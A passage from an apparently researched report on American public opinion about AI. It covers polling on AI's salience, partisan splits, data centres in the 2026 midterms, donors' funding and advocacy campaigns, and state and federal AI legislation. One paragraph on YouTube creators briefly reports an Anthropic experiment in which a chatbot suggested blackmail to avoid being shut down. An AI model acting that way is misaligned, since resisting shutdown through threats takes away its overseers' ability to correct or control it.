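| Named one issue for candidates to discuss | Daniller and colleagues, July 2026 | Under 4 |
| Chose their two top issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6 |
| Named up to five problems for the government | AP-NORC, December 2025 | 13 at most |
| Rated the construction of data centres "extremely important" to their vote | Gallup, reported by EconoTimes, October 2026 | 30 |
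| Counted AI among the most important issues for their vote | AP-NORC, reported by EconoTimes, October 2026 | 35 |
| Wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress | Sanders and Catalini, October 2026 | About 40 |

The question format changes AI's percentage far more than its standing relative to other issues. Of the eight goals for Congress that Sanders and Catalini list, AI laws tied for fifth with investigating the Trump administration. That is roughly 70% of the way down the list, close to AI's rank of 29th out of 39, which is about 75% of the way down. The economy's share also rises, from 29% in Pew's open-ended question to 85% when people rated each issue.

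This makes it hard to say how much AI's salience grew in 2026. The difference in format could account for the entire gap between The Argument's 6% in June and AP-NORC's 35% in October, so the two figures don't establish that salience rose after the industry's public warnings in September. Blue Rose's ranking is better evidence of growth because it compares AI's position with its position a year earlier, but it dates from before the autumn.

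### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats said AI's risks were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That 24-point gap is too large to be chance, and it seems to be recent, since YouGov found liberals and conservatives about equally concerned about extinction in 2023.

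One possible reason for the gap is that people tend to be gloomier when the other party holds the White House. Saad found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) that in October Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. In 2023, before the gap opened, the president was a Democrat. If the gap shrinks under the next Democratic president, it probably had little to do with AI.

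Voters also don't see AI as belonging to either party. In Pew's July survey, 22% agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% agreed with the Republicans, and 51% agreed with neither. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked in October which party people trusted to do a better job on AI, and 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. "Neither" was more common for AI than for any other issue in both polls. The next highest were the budget deficit in July (33%) and government corruption in October (41%). Some people who answered "neither" on AI will have rejected both parties' positions, but many probably didn't know them.

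In July, the Democrats and Republicans were level on both AI and the economy. In October, a different pollster found the Democrats ahead by 7 points on AI, a larger lead than chance would explain, and by 9 points on the economy. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the change is uncertain, but the Democrats seem to have gained across issues rather than on AI in particular.

Democrats and Republicans still share many worries about AI. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes concern about AI's effect on jobs as bipartisan, and large majorities of both parties in the University of Maryland's survey supported testing AI programs. For now, the parties differ more in how alarmed they are than in what they want done.

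### Did AI affect votes in November 2026?

Few people can have voted mainly on AI in the midterm elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy. That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including health care, immigration, the war and AI. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that NBC's exit polls also found voters were most concerned with economics.

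Data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, were a bigger factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Big majorities opposed building one in their community, both nationally and in every state with a close Senate race. This supports the idea that AI matters more to people once it is physically nearby. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". But people can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no view on AI itself.

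CBS News says opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most people who opposed them voted Democratic. That could happen even if the issue changed no votes. Suppose Democrats win 52% of votes and Republicans 48%, and that 80% of Democratic voters and 60% of Republican voters oppose a local data centre. Opponents would have voted Democratic by 59% to 41%, because Democrats were more likely to be opponents. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed data centres and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, which suggests that the issue rarely outweighed party loyalty. It could still have decided a close race by changing a few votes or raising turnout, but exit polls are not precise enough to detect that.

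In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers. They correctly predicted voters' top concern, but a question about the top three issues could not show how many voters would treat data centres as a secondary concern.

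### Would a crisis change this?

Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a leading issue. Jain expects something similar and compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022.

Responses to AP-NORC's open-ended question support the comparison but also show its limits. In 2020, 2% of Americans named abortion as a priority for the government. The share had risen to 16% by December 2024 but fell to 4% a year later. An event can therefore make an issue much more salient, but the effect may not last.

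One reason to expect AI to remain a low priority for voters is that the parties don't offer a clear choice on it. Battiston and colleagues' experiment also suggests that when politicians argue about AI, voters may become less willing to act, at least when they hear the optimistic side. In October, after the September warnings, AI still ranked far behind the economy. Jain is not confident either way and says anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

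The kind of crisis probably matters. After the abortion ruling, voters knew what had happened, when it happened and which party to blame. A disaster traceable to one AI system might have a similar effect. Layoffs spread over several years might never produce a single event like that, and many of the people affected would tell pollsters their top issue was jobs or the economy rather than AI.

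## Does public opinion steer philanthropic funding?

Foundations often mention public concern when they announce money for work on AI, but the main announcements of 2025 and 2026 don't show that a poll changed what anyone funded. Donors' influence on public opinion is easier to document, because some openly pay for polls, videos and advertisements meant to make the public care more about AI.

### Humanity AI and the Pew figures

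Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, have pledged $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. In May 2026 it announced more than $18 million in grants, with $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million for a later open call. As background, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* cites Pew findings that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI and that 55% want more control over how it is used in their lives.

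When the coalition announced its pledge at its launch in autumn 2025, the MacArthur Foundation gave several reasons for it, such as workers wondering whether AI would replace them, but did not yet cite a poll. The launch announcement already promised people "a powerful voice" in decisions about AI. The largest grant in May 2026, $3 million for a project on how communities can have a say in AI, fits Pew's 55% finding well, but it fits the original plan equally well.

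In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) opened its $10 million call for proposals, writing that people were "demanding more agency and voice" and that it was responding. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) also refers to "widespread concern" and "public anxiety". Neither document names a poll. The call covers education, labour and culture, three of the five priorities at Humanity AI's launch.

Humanity AI cited public opinion, but the record contains no evidence that polls influenced its funding. The founders clearly had an impression of the public mood, and polls may have helped form it, but they could also have got it from the news or from the organisations they already funded.

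### What the jobs programmes give as their reasons

The Rockefeller Foundation cites a poll in support of its $100 million jobs programme, but the poll was not about AI. Gallup found that American workers' optimism about jobs fell from 46% to 28% in a year (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026). The three-year programme, announced in April 2026, is for communities where many people are out of work or at risk of losing it, including places vulnerable to AI. For AI, the foundation relies on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study estimating that existing models could replace 11.7% of the workforce.

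The foundation's other explanations hardly mention public opinion. Rockefeller Foundation's *A Fair Shot for Every Community* reports that about a third of US counties are now "distressed", nearly twice as many as in 2000, and describes the effects of the timber industry's decline on a town in Washington state. In Axios' *Rockefeller Foundation's $100M jobs bet targets AI disruption*, Derek Kilmer, a senior vice president at the foundation, said that societies can either help people adapt to economic change or "absorb the consequences for decades". The foundation could have launched the same programme for these reasons without any polling on AI.

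The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, cited no poll when it committed an initial $250 million to economic disruption in May 2026. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, argue that AI will bring huge economic changes, that nobody knows how far or how fast they will go, and that there is little time to prepare. They also invite people to describe how AI is affecting their work and communities, to catch what formal research may miss. Because respondents choose to write in, their answers may produce useful ideas but can't show how common any experience is.

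Smaller and newer programmes give similar reasons. The James Irvine Foundation, which works on behalf of low-income workers in California, has given nearly $2.9 million to 11 organisations for AI work since 2024. Howard (2026), in *Shaping California’s AI future with workers at the center*, explains this funding by the foundation's mission. RAISE US, a non-profit that started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training, is partnered with the OpenAI Foundation and several large companies. Its co-founder Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, told the Associated Press that unemployment could "destabilize our country and our democracy", according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). She was worried about how the public might react to future mass unemployment, which polls of current opinion can't measure.

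Funders that don't cite polls may still respond to public opinion. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, so it has a financial reason to worry about hostility to AI companies and a good reason not to say so. Public opinion may also have influenced Anthropic, which committed a 5% stake in itself to a public benefit fund in October 2026. Pillai (2026), in *AI Philanthropy*, values the stake at about $48 billion. The headline of The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) mentions the gift and the backlash together, but the newspaper's framing doesn't establish the company's motive.

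### Does the money go where the fear is?

Far more Americans told YouGov they were very concerned about jobs than about extinction risk, so if donors followed public worry, they would give more to work on jobs. The recent announcements seem to fit that pattern, but the sums are hard to compare.

For work on catastrophic risk, the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI's share at 86%, or about $30 million. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a much larger donor. Its technical AI safety team alone gave away $140 million in 2025, according to The Counterfactual, a blog about AI safety strategy.

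| Funder | Date | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | April 2026 | $100 million | 3 years | Jobs in struggling communities |
| OpenAI Foundation | May 2026 | $250 million at first | Not stated | Economic disruption from AI |
| RAISE US | June 2026 | Over $500 million | Not stated | Education and training for workers |
| Humanity AI | Autumn 2025 | $500 million | 5 years | Labour, education, culture, democracy and security |
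| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | About $30 million | 1 year | AI, mostly catastrophic risk |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety team | 2025 | $140 million | 1 year | Technical research on AI safety |

The first three rows add up to $850 million for workers, about five times the roughly $170 million in the last two. But the $850 million is promised money, some of the OpenAI Foundation's money may be counted twice, and much of the Rockefeller programme would make sense even without AI. Spread over three years, the $850 million would come to about $280 million a year. The $170 million covers a single year and leaves out other safety donors and the rest of Coefficient Giving's AI work.

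The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Much of that money predates ChatGPT and the jump in public concern in 2023, so these donors evidently weren't waiting for the public to agree. Some would even see public indifference as a reason to give, since governments may neglect a risk that few people worry about.

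The OpenAI Foundation's priorities also did not clearly follow rising fears about jobs. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) listed "jobs and economic impact" among the areas that would share at least $1 billion over the next year. By October 2026, the foundation's front page listed life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy as its three priority programmes, but not the economic programme. This omission does not prove a cut, because the foundation may have organised its work differently, but it is not what one would expect from a funder that followed the polls.

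### Paying to turn concern into pressure

Some donors want to change public opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a recent shift among AI safety groups from persuading elites to reaching the general public. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme that began in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Its *2025 Grants* also lists support for an investigative series on the AI industry, film and digital content about AI's risks, and a faith-based initiative in Utah. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

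In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It is spending $1.2 million of that in North Carolina on television, streaming and online advertisements, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). Hardin (2026) writes in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that regulating AI already has "massive bipartisan support" and that the campaign will show how policymakers are at odds with their constituents. The institute thus presents public opinion as both a reason for the campaign and something the campaign should strengthen. Donors also give to political committees such as Public First Action, which had raised more than $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards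 group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The Counterfactual argues for spending far more, including billions for mass media, movement building and political organisations. It starts from AI's low salience. In the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, AI came near the bottom of 30 issues with 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living. If most people already support regulation but don't vote or call their representatives over it, donors could get more from mobilising supporters than from winning new ones. Media companies and campaign consultants also know how to spend large sums quickly, whereas the AI safety field has only a few thousand people and few experienced grantmakers.

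The essay's main example of a missed opportunity is a documentary, *The AI Doc*, which took $713,480 at the US box office, or about 64,000 tickets. The essay contrasts this with *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media that it says reached 100 million households through Netflix, and concludes that distribution was the problem. But the trailer for *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views on YouTube, around 90 for every ticket. Many of those views will have come from other countries or repeat viewers, but plenty of Americans seem to have heard of the film and didn't go to see it. Reaching people is evidently not enough to make them act. Researchers found the same when few of the people who had promised to sign an AI petition did so.

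Donors seem more willing to fund content than research into what works. In late 2025, Nadel asked for $52,747 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, to test messages experimentally (*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, 2025). With 15 days left, nobody had pledged anything. One proposal on one website is thin evidence, and it may have had weaknesses that put donors off. Since then, Common Signals has sought money for an American pilot that would test both messages and the people who deliver them, and share the results with the field. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, promises campaigns using messaging "proven to move people from concern to action". Published experiments don't yet justify "proven", because most measured what people said in a single sitting.

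### Objections to the campaigns

Critics of these campaigns worry that they will polarise opinion about AI. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to opposing camps had made policymakers treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist. Hickok thinks this weakens policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagree about how serious AI's risks are, which is consistent with this worry, but attitudes to the president could also explain it.

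Industry figures also accuse the campaigners of causing a backlash. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for people's negative feelings about the technology. The timing doesn't support this as a general explanation, because Pew recorded nearly all of the rise in concern by the summer of 2023, well before the Future of Life Institute's media programme and state advertisements. The institute's open letter calling for a pause came out that spring, however, and may have contributed. Chris Lehane of OpenAI made a more serious charge, blaming inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One attack is little evidence of how such messages affect most people, but campaigners who reach tens of millions have to consider how a few of them might react.

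Another objection is that creators seeking a mass audience have an incentive to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, described one that did poorly at first. It covered an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail further down in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Donors who judge projects by audience size will tend to encourage such choices. Not every sponsored creator endorses the most extreme claims. Hank Green, who made a paid video with the campaign group ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

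The Counterfactual anticipates the charge that all this is astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. It argues that parents, workers and privacy advocates have real grievances, and that donors would fund them openly. That is a good answer to the charge of fakery, but if donors pay to make an issue more prominent, politicians can no longer tell from its prominence how much people would have cared anyway. The same applies to the industry's campaigns.

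### Who pays for the polls

Funders also use surveys as research. Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey tracks attitudes to charitable giving and to several causes, including AI. Rethink Priorities can use the results to tell donors where support is growing, or whether a cause would be hard to explain to the public. Dreksler and colleagues urge caution in using such surveys for strategy. A funder who chooses between causes based on one question could easily be responding to its wording rather than to public opinion.

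A survey released alongside a grant may serve more as publicity than research. In an example from outside AI, the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) released a 34-country poll in September 2025 that showed support for international cooperation, and on the same day announced a $50 million initiative to promote it. The foundation must have planned the initiative before then. It may have seen early poll results while planning it, or it may have commissioned the poll to support a decision it had already made.

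The AI Policy Institute, the most prominent advocacy pollster on AI safety, gets much of its money from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its appeal on Manifund, the institute reports about $2.3 million in charitable funding over 12 months and itemises $1.635 million in grants from the fund, the second-largest sum for any organisation on the fund's 2025 list. The grants are for general support, not particular polls. About a quarter of the institute's $3.87 million budget for 2026, or just under $1 million, is for polling, research and events combined.

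The institute says its mission is to "channel public concern into effective governance", and it uses polls to show politicians what voters want. It calls its work an independent counterweight to industry-funded narratives. It is independent of AI companies but depends on a donor with strong views on the subject. Opponents of regulation have the same problem, since the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet paid for polls that suited their own positions.

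Donors' money also reaches more neutral research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published Dreksler and colleagues' guide to public opinion, though $696,000 of this depended on matching gifts from others. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 grants include an AI project at an institute that studies marriage and family life. That description fits the Institute for Family Studies, whose polls found majorities against blocking state AI laws. These funding ties don't show that a donor influenced a result, but they are relevant when counting how many separate groups have reached the same finding.

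### How polls and grants can justify each other

When the same donors fund polls and campaigns, the argument for a campaign can become circular. For example, a donor might pay for a survey that finds strong support for regulation. Campaigners then cite the survey as a public mandate, and the donor cites that mandate as a reason to fund them. Even if each step is honest, the only evidence of public support is the survey the donor paid for.

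The Future of Life Institute's work in early 2026 comes close to this. It launched its advertising campaign on February 9, polled 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, and published the results in March alongside a declaration of principles for AI. In the poll, 80% preferred a statement whose aims included AI serving people, humans staying in charge, protecting children and holding companies accountable, while 10% preferred one in which AI moves fast without heavy rules and markets decide. The institute called this "a clear mandate for policymakers".

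Hardly anyone would reject every part of the first statement, and a respondent who liked only the protection of children had no better option to choose, so the 80% doesn't measure support for any single principle. The institute also asked about the principles separately, and for most of them 69% to 85% of respondents agreed, but those questions invited people to agree with statements the institute had written.

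A conclusion can be true even if the evidence for it is circular. The University of Maryland's more balanced survey also found broad support for testing AI programs, so the case for some regulation doesn't depend on the Future of Life Institute's polling. Humanity AI avoids most of this circularity by citing Pew, which has no campaign to promote. A funder could check its own case by asking an opponent to help write the poll questions, as the AI Policy Institute did for SB 1047, and committing to publish the results whatever they are.

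### What would show that opinion moved money

Timing alone is weak evidence that polls influence funders. The Irvine Foundation began exploring AI in 2023, the year public concern jumped, but ChatGPT had just come out and could have prompted both. Growth in donors' wealth could also make funding and concern rise together. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of Coefficient Giving's money, put at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Progress in AI can make these companies more valuable and the public more worried, so safety funding could rise along with public concern even if polls had no effect on donors.

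Documents from inside a foundation would be better evidence, especially a strategy paper in which staff changed a budget and gave a poll as the reason. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) documents a different kind of influence, stating that the foundation launched its fund for community organisations on the recommendation of its Nonprofit Commission. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent statement about a poll on AI.

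The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method could allow a more precise test of whether public opinion influences funding. Its evaluators estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, then adjust their estimates after discussion. If the fund recorded these estimates before and after evaluators saw a new poll, it could measure the change. If it showed the poll to only a random half of the evaluators, it could also separate the poll's effect from the effect of discussion.

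So far, opinion research seems most likely to have influenced what donors' campaigns talk about. In late 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, recommended that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute ran advertisements about the "hands" that built America, and its launch announcement quoted a mother whose son had died by suicide after using a chatbot. The Seismic Foundation then endorsed the institute's declaration. This sequence is consistent with opinion research having shaped the message, but the institute may have chosen these themes for its own reasons, and it has not said that the research played a part.

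## Do governments respond to public opinion on AI?

Most American voters don't want Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and so far Congress hasn't. Even more Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, but Congress has enacted no major law on AI job loss. Opinion alone can't explain both outcomes, and there is little evidence that a poll changed any official's decision in either case.

### When policy follows opinion

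In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined several hundred changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. That doesn't prove opinion caused the policy changes, because one event can influence both voters and lawmakers. ChatGPT's release may be an example. In the months afterward, public concern jumped, and the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023 (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025).

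Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 policy questions. Once they had accounted for the views of affluent Americans and interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate influence. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on roughly nine questions in ten, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Even so, the 43% figure suggests that 80% support in an AI poll doesn't make a policy likely to be adopted.

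Politicians have more reason to follow public opinion on issues that voters care about. On issues they care little about, which the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls "quiet politics", business lobbies tend to win because hardly anyone else follows the details. AI ranks low among voters' priorities, so on this theory companies should mostly get their way. But competition between the parties could limit companies' influence. About half of Americans trust neither party on AI, so either party could gain by taking a popular position.

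Leaders also shape the opinion they later cite. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue that American leaders used polls mainly to find wording that would win support for policies they had already chosen. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that on divisive issues, people tend to adopt the position of their own party's politicians and rely less on the arguments.

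Polls can change how legislators vote. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico about a state spending proposal and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. In later experiments, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered American politicians similar reports on several issues. Few politicians looked at them, and their beliefs about their constituents became no more accurate. A poll therefore seems most likely to matter when it covers a specific upcoming vote and the legislator reads it. No comparable experiment on an AI bill is available, so the evidence on AI has to come from timing, officials' explanations and comparisons between similar cases.

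### Do officials see AI differently from the public?

A survey of local politicians found few signs that officials would ignore public opinion on AI because they disagree with it. Hatz and colleagues surveyed random samples of elected officials in American counties, towns and townships, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, about three times the margin of error. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic officials. In April 2023, 70% of the public wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, which falls between that year's figures for Republican and Democratic officials.

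Officials also became gloomier. In 2022 they were almost evenly split on whether AI's effects up to 2100 would be positive (37%) or negative (35%). A year later, 22% said positive and 55% negative. Pew recorded a similar jump in public concern, but its survey ran in July and August 2023, after the officials had answered, so they can't have been reacting to it. They may have seen other polls from the spring, but more likely ChatGPT and the news about it affected both officials and the public.

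48% of officials expected AI to reduce employment in their own community, and 17% expected it to increase it. The public looked more pessimistic in Pew's 2024 survey, but Pew asked about the whole country rather than people's own communities. Three quarters of officials supported retraining for people at risk of losing work to automation. Only 24% thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would benefit the country.

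Although the officials agreed with the public, many were not ready to act. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The survey is more than three years old, and these officials don't vote on federal bills. Still, it suggests that not knowing enough about AI and not seeing it as their responsibility held them back more than disagreement with voters did.

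### Why the Senate dropped the 2025 moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In June, 55% of 763 voters opposed such a measure, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. The institute had criticised the moratorium, but the question, whether people supported "legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", was fairly plain. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

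The outcome matched majority opinion, but the lopsided vote exaggerates how much senators disliked the moratorium. It started with the support of the White House and of Republican leaders in both chambers, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who had championed it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The collapse of its support in the last few days needs explaining, since public opinion can hardly have changed much in that time.

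Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. On June 30, 2025, a coalition of over 130 organizations working on children's safety and consumer protection wrote to Senate leaders to object. The exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so state laws protecting children could still have been blocked. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks the letter prompted Blackburn to abandon the deal. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole moratorium.

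Money was another reason for opposition. Cruz had tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants to satisfy the Senate's rules on budget bills. Campaigners warned states that if they regulated AI, they could lose access to the full $42 billion broadband programme, not just $500 million of new money, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and they had their own powers and budgets to protect regardless of what their voters thought about AI.

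Organised opposition can also convey public opinion. The conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* combined a petition with the group's own poll. Senators may have taken the calls and signatures as a sign of what other voters thought. But callers and petitioners choose to take part, so they show how strongly some people feel rather than what most people want.

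Neither AP nor Axios credits a poll with changing the result. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Institute for Family Studies' article about its poll, but it leaves out the percentages and uses a passage on the state laws the moratorium would void, such as those against deepfake pornography. Cantwell's statement after the vote also defended state laws on robocalls and deepfakes.

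The vote was not a response to fear of extinction either. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the opposition had almost nothing to do with the dangers its author worries about most. Most public arguments were about children, artists, consumers and the power of technology companies.

### Later attempts at preemption

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was interested in adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New poll shows Americans overwhelmingly oppose federal preemption of state AI regulations*. The institute's poll again found about three opponents for every supporter, and Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

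In December 2025, President Trump then signed an executive order telling officials to list state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge. States with such laws could also lose broadband funding. The order needed no votes in Congress, so pressure on individual legislators could not stop it. Just before the order, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, wrote in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the administration was ignoring "the public's views entirely". That goes too far, since polls with other wordings had found a majority for a single national policy, but the White House did ignore the most direct polls on whether to block the states.

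In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, leading AI companies would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The same day, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published polls from both sponsors' districts (*Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws*, 2026).

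| Share of likely voters (%) | Obernolte's district (866 people) | Trahan's district (637 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 56 | 63 |
| Less likely to support a candidate who backed this | 43 | 58 |
| Oppose weakening laws on chatbots | 58 | 71 |
| Less likely to support a candidate who backed this | 53 | 66 |

District polls are a sensible way to press lawmakers, because they cover the people who can vote them out. But the "less likely" figures overstate the electoral danger. Both a Democrat who would never have voted for Obernolte and a loyal Republican who is slightly annoyed can truthfully choose "less likely". One item was also openly partisan. It found that 51% in Trahan's district had serious concerns about Trahan backing policies favoured by executives who were paying for Trump's ballroom.

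Trahan eventually changed position. In July, Trahan was an original cosponsor of Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models that was meant to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", in the words of Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, which does not override stronger state laws, and then argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms.

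This is the closest American case to a lawmaker following public opinion, and Trahan does cite voters, but it is weak evidence that the district poll changed anything. Trahan cosponsored a bill for uniform national rules seven weeks after the poll came out, and dropped preemption only after Democrats had won the midterms and no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. More than 40 organisations had also urged Trahan to reject any deal that affected state laws. Obernolte received a similar poll and has not joined the revised bill. Party and the election result explain the difference between the two sponsors better than the polls do.

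Candidates can also learn what voters think by talking to them. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) reports hearing on the campaign trail of a deep divide between ordinary people and the powerful over AI. The title refers to a trade agreement that many American workers blame for factory closures. Such conversations are a poor sample of the electorate, but they may influence a candidate more than poll results do.

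### Frontier safety laws in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed another a year later. Pew's surveys showed almost no change in public concern about AI over that period, so something other than a shift in concern must explain most of the difference.

Newsom did not rely on any of the conflicting polls about the first bill, SB 1047, in his message vetoing it. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Several of those companies had lobbied against the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress.

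SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the law leaves out SB 1047's outside audits and some of its liability. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended an approach based on transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and industry opposition was milder than the year before. Support among voters may explain why Newsom promised to keep working on the subject, but it can't explain why the weaker bill became law.

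Organised interests seem to have affected the details of New York's law in a similar way. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also covers the largest AI developers, in June 2025. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Polls seldom ask about such details and few voters would notice them, so a governor can sign a popular bill, get credit for it and still give companies much of what they asked for.

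### The federal bills

Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December for regulating the most advanced models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. None would override stronger state laws,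 which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

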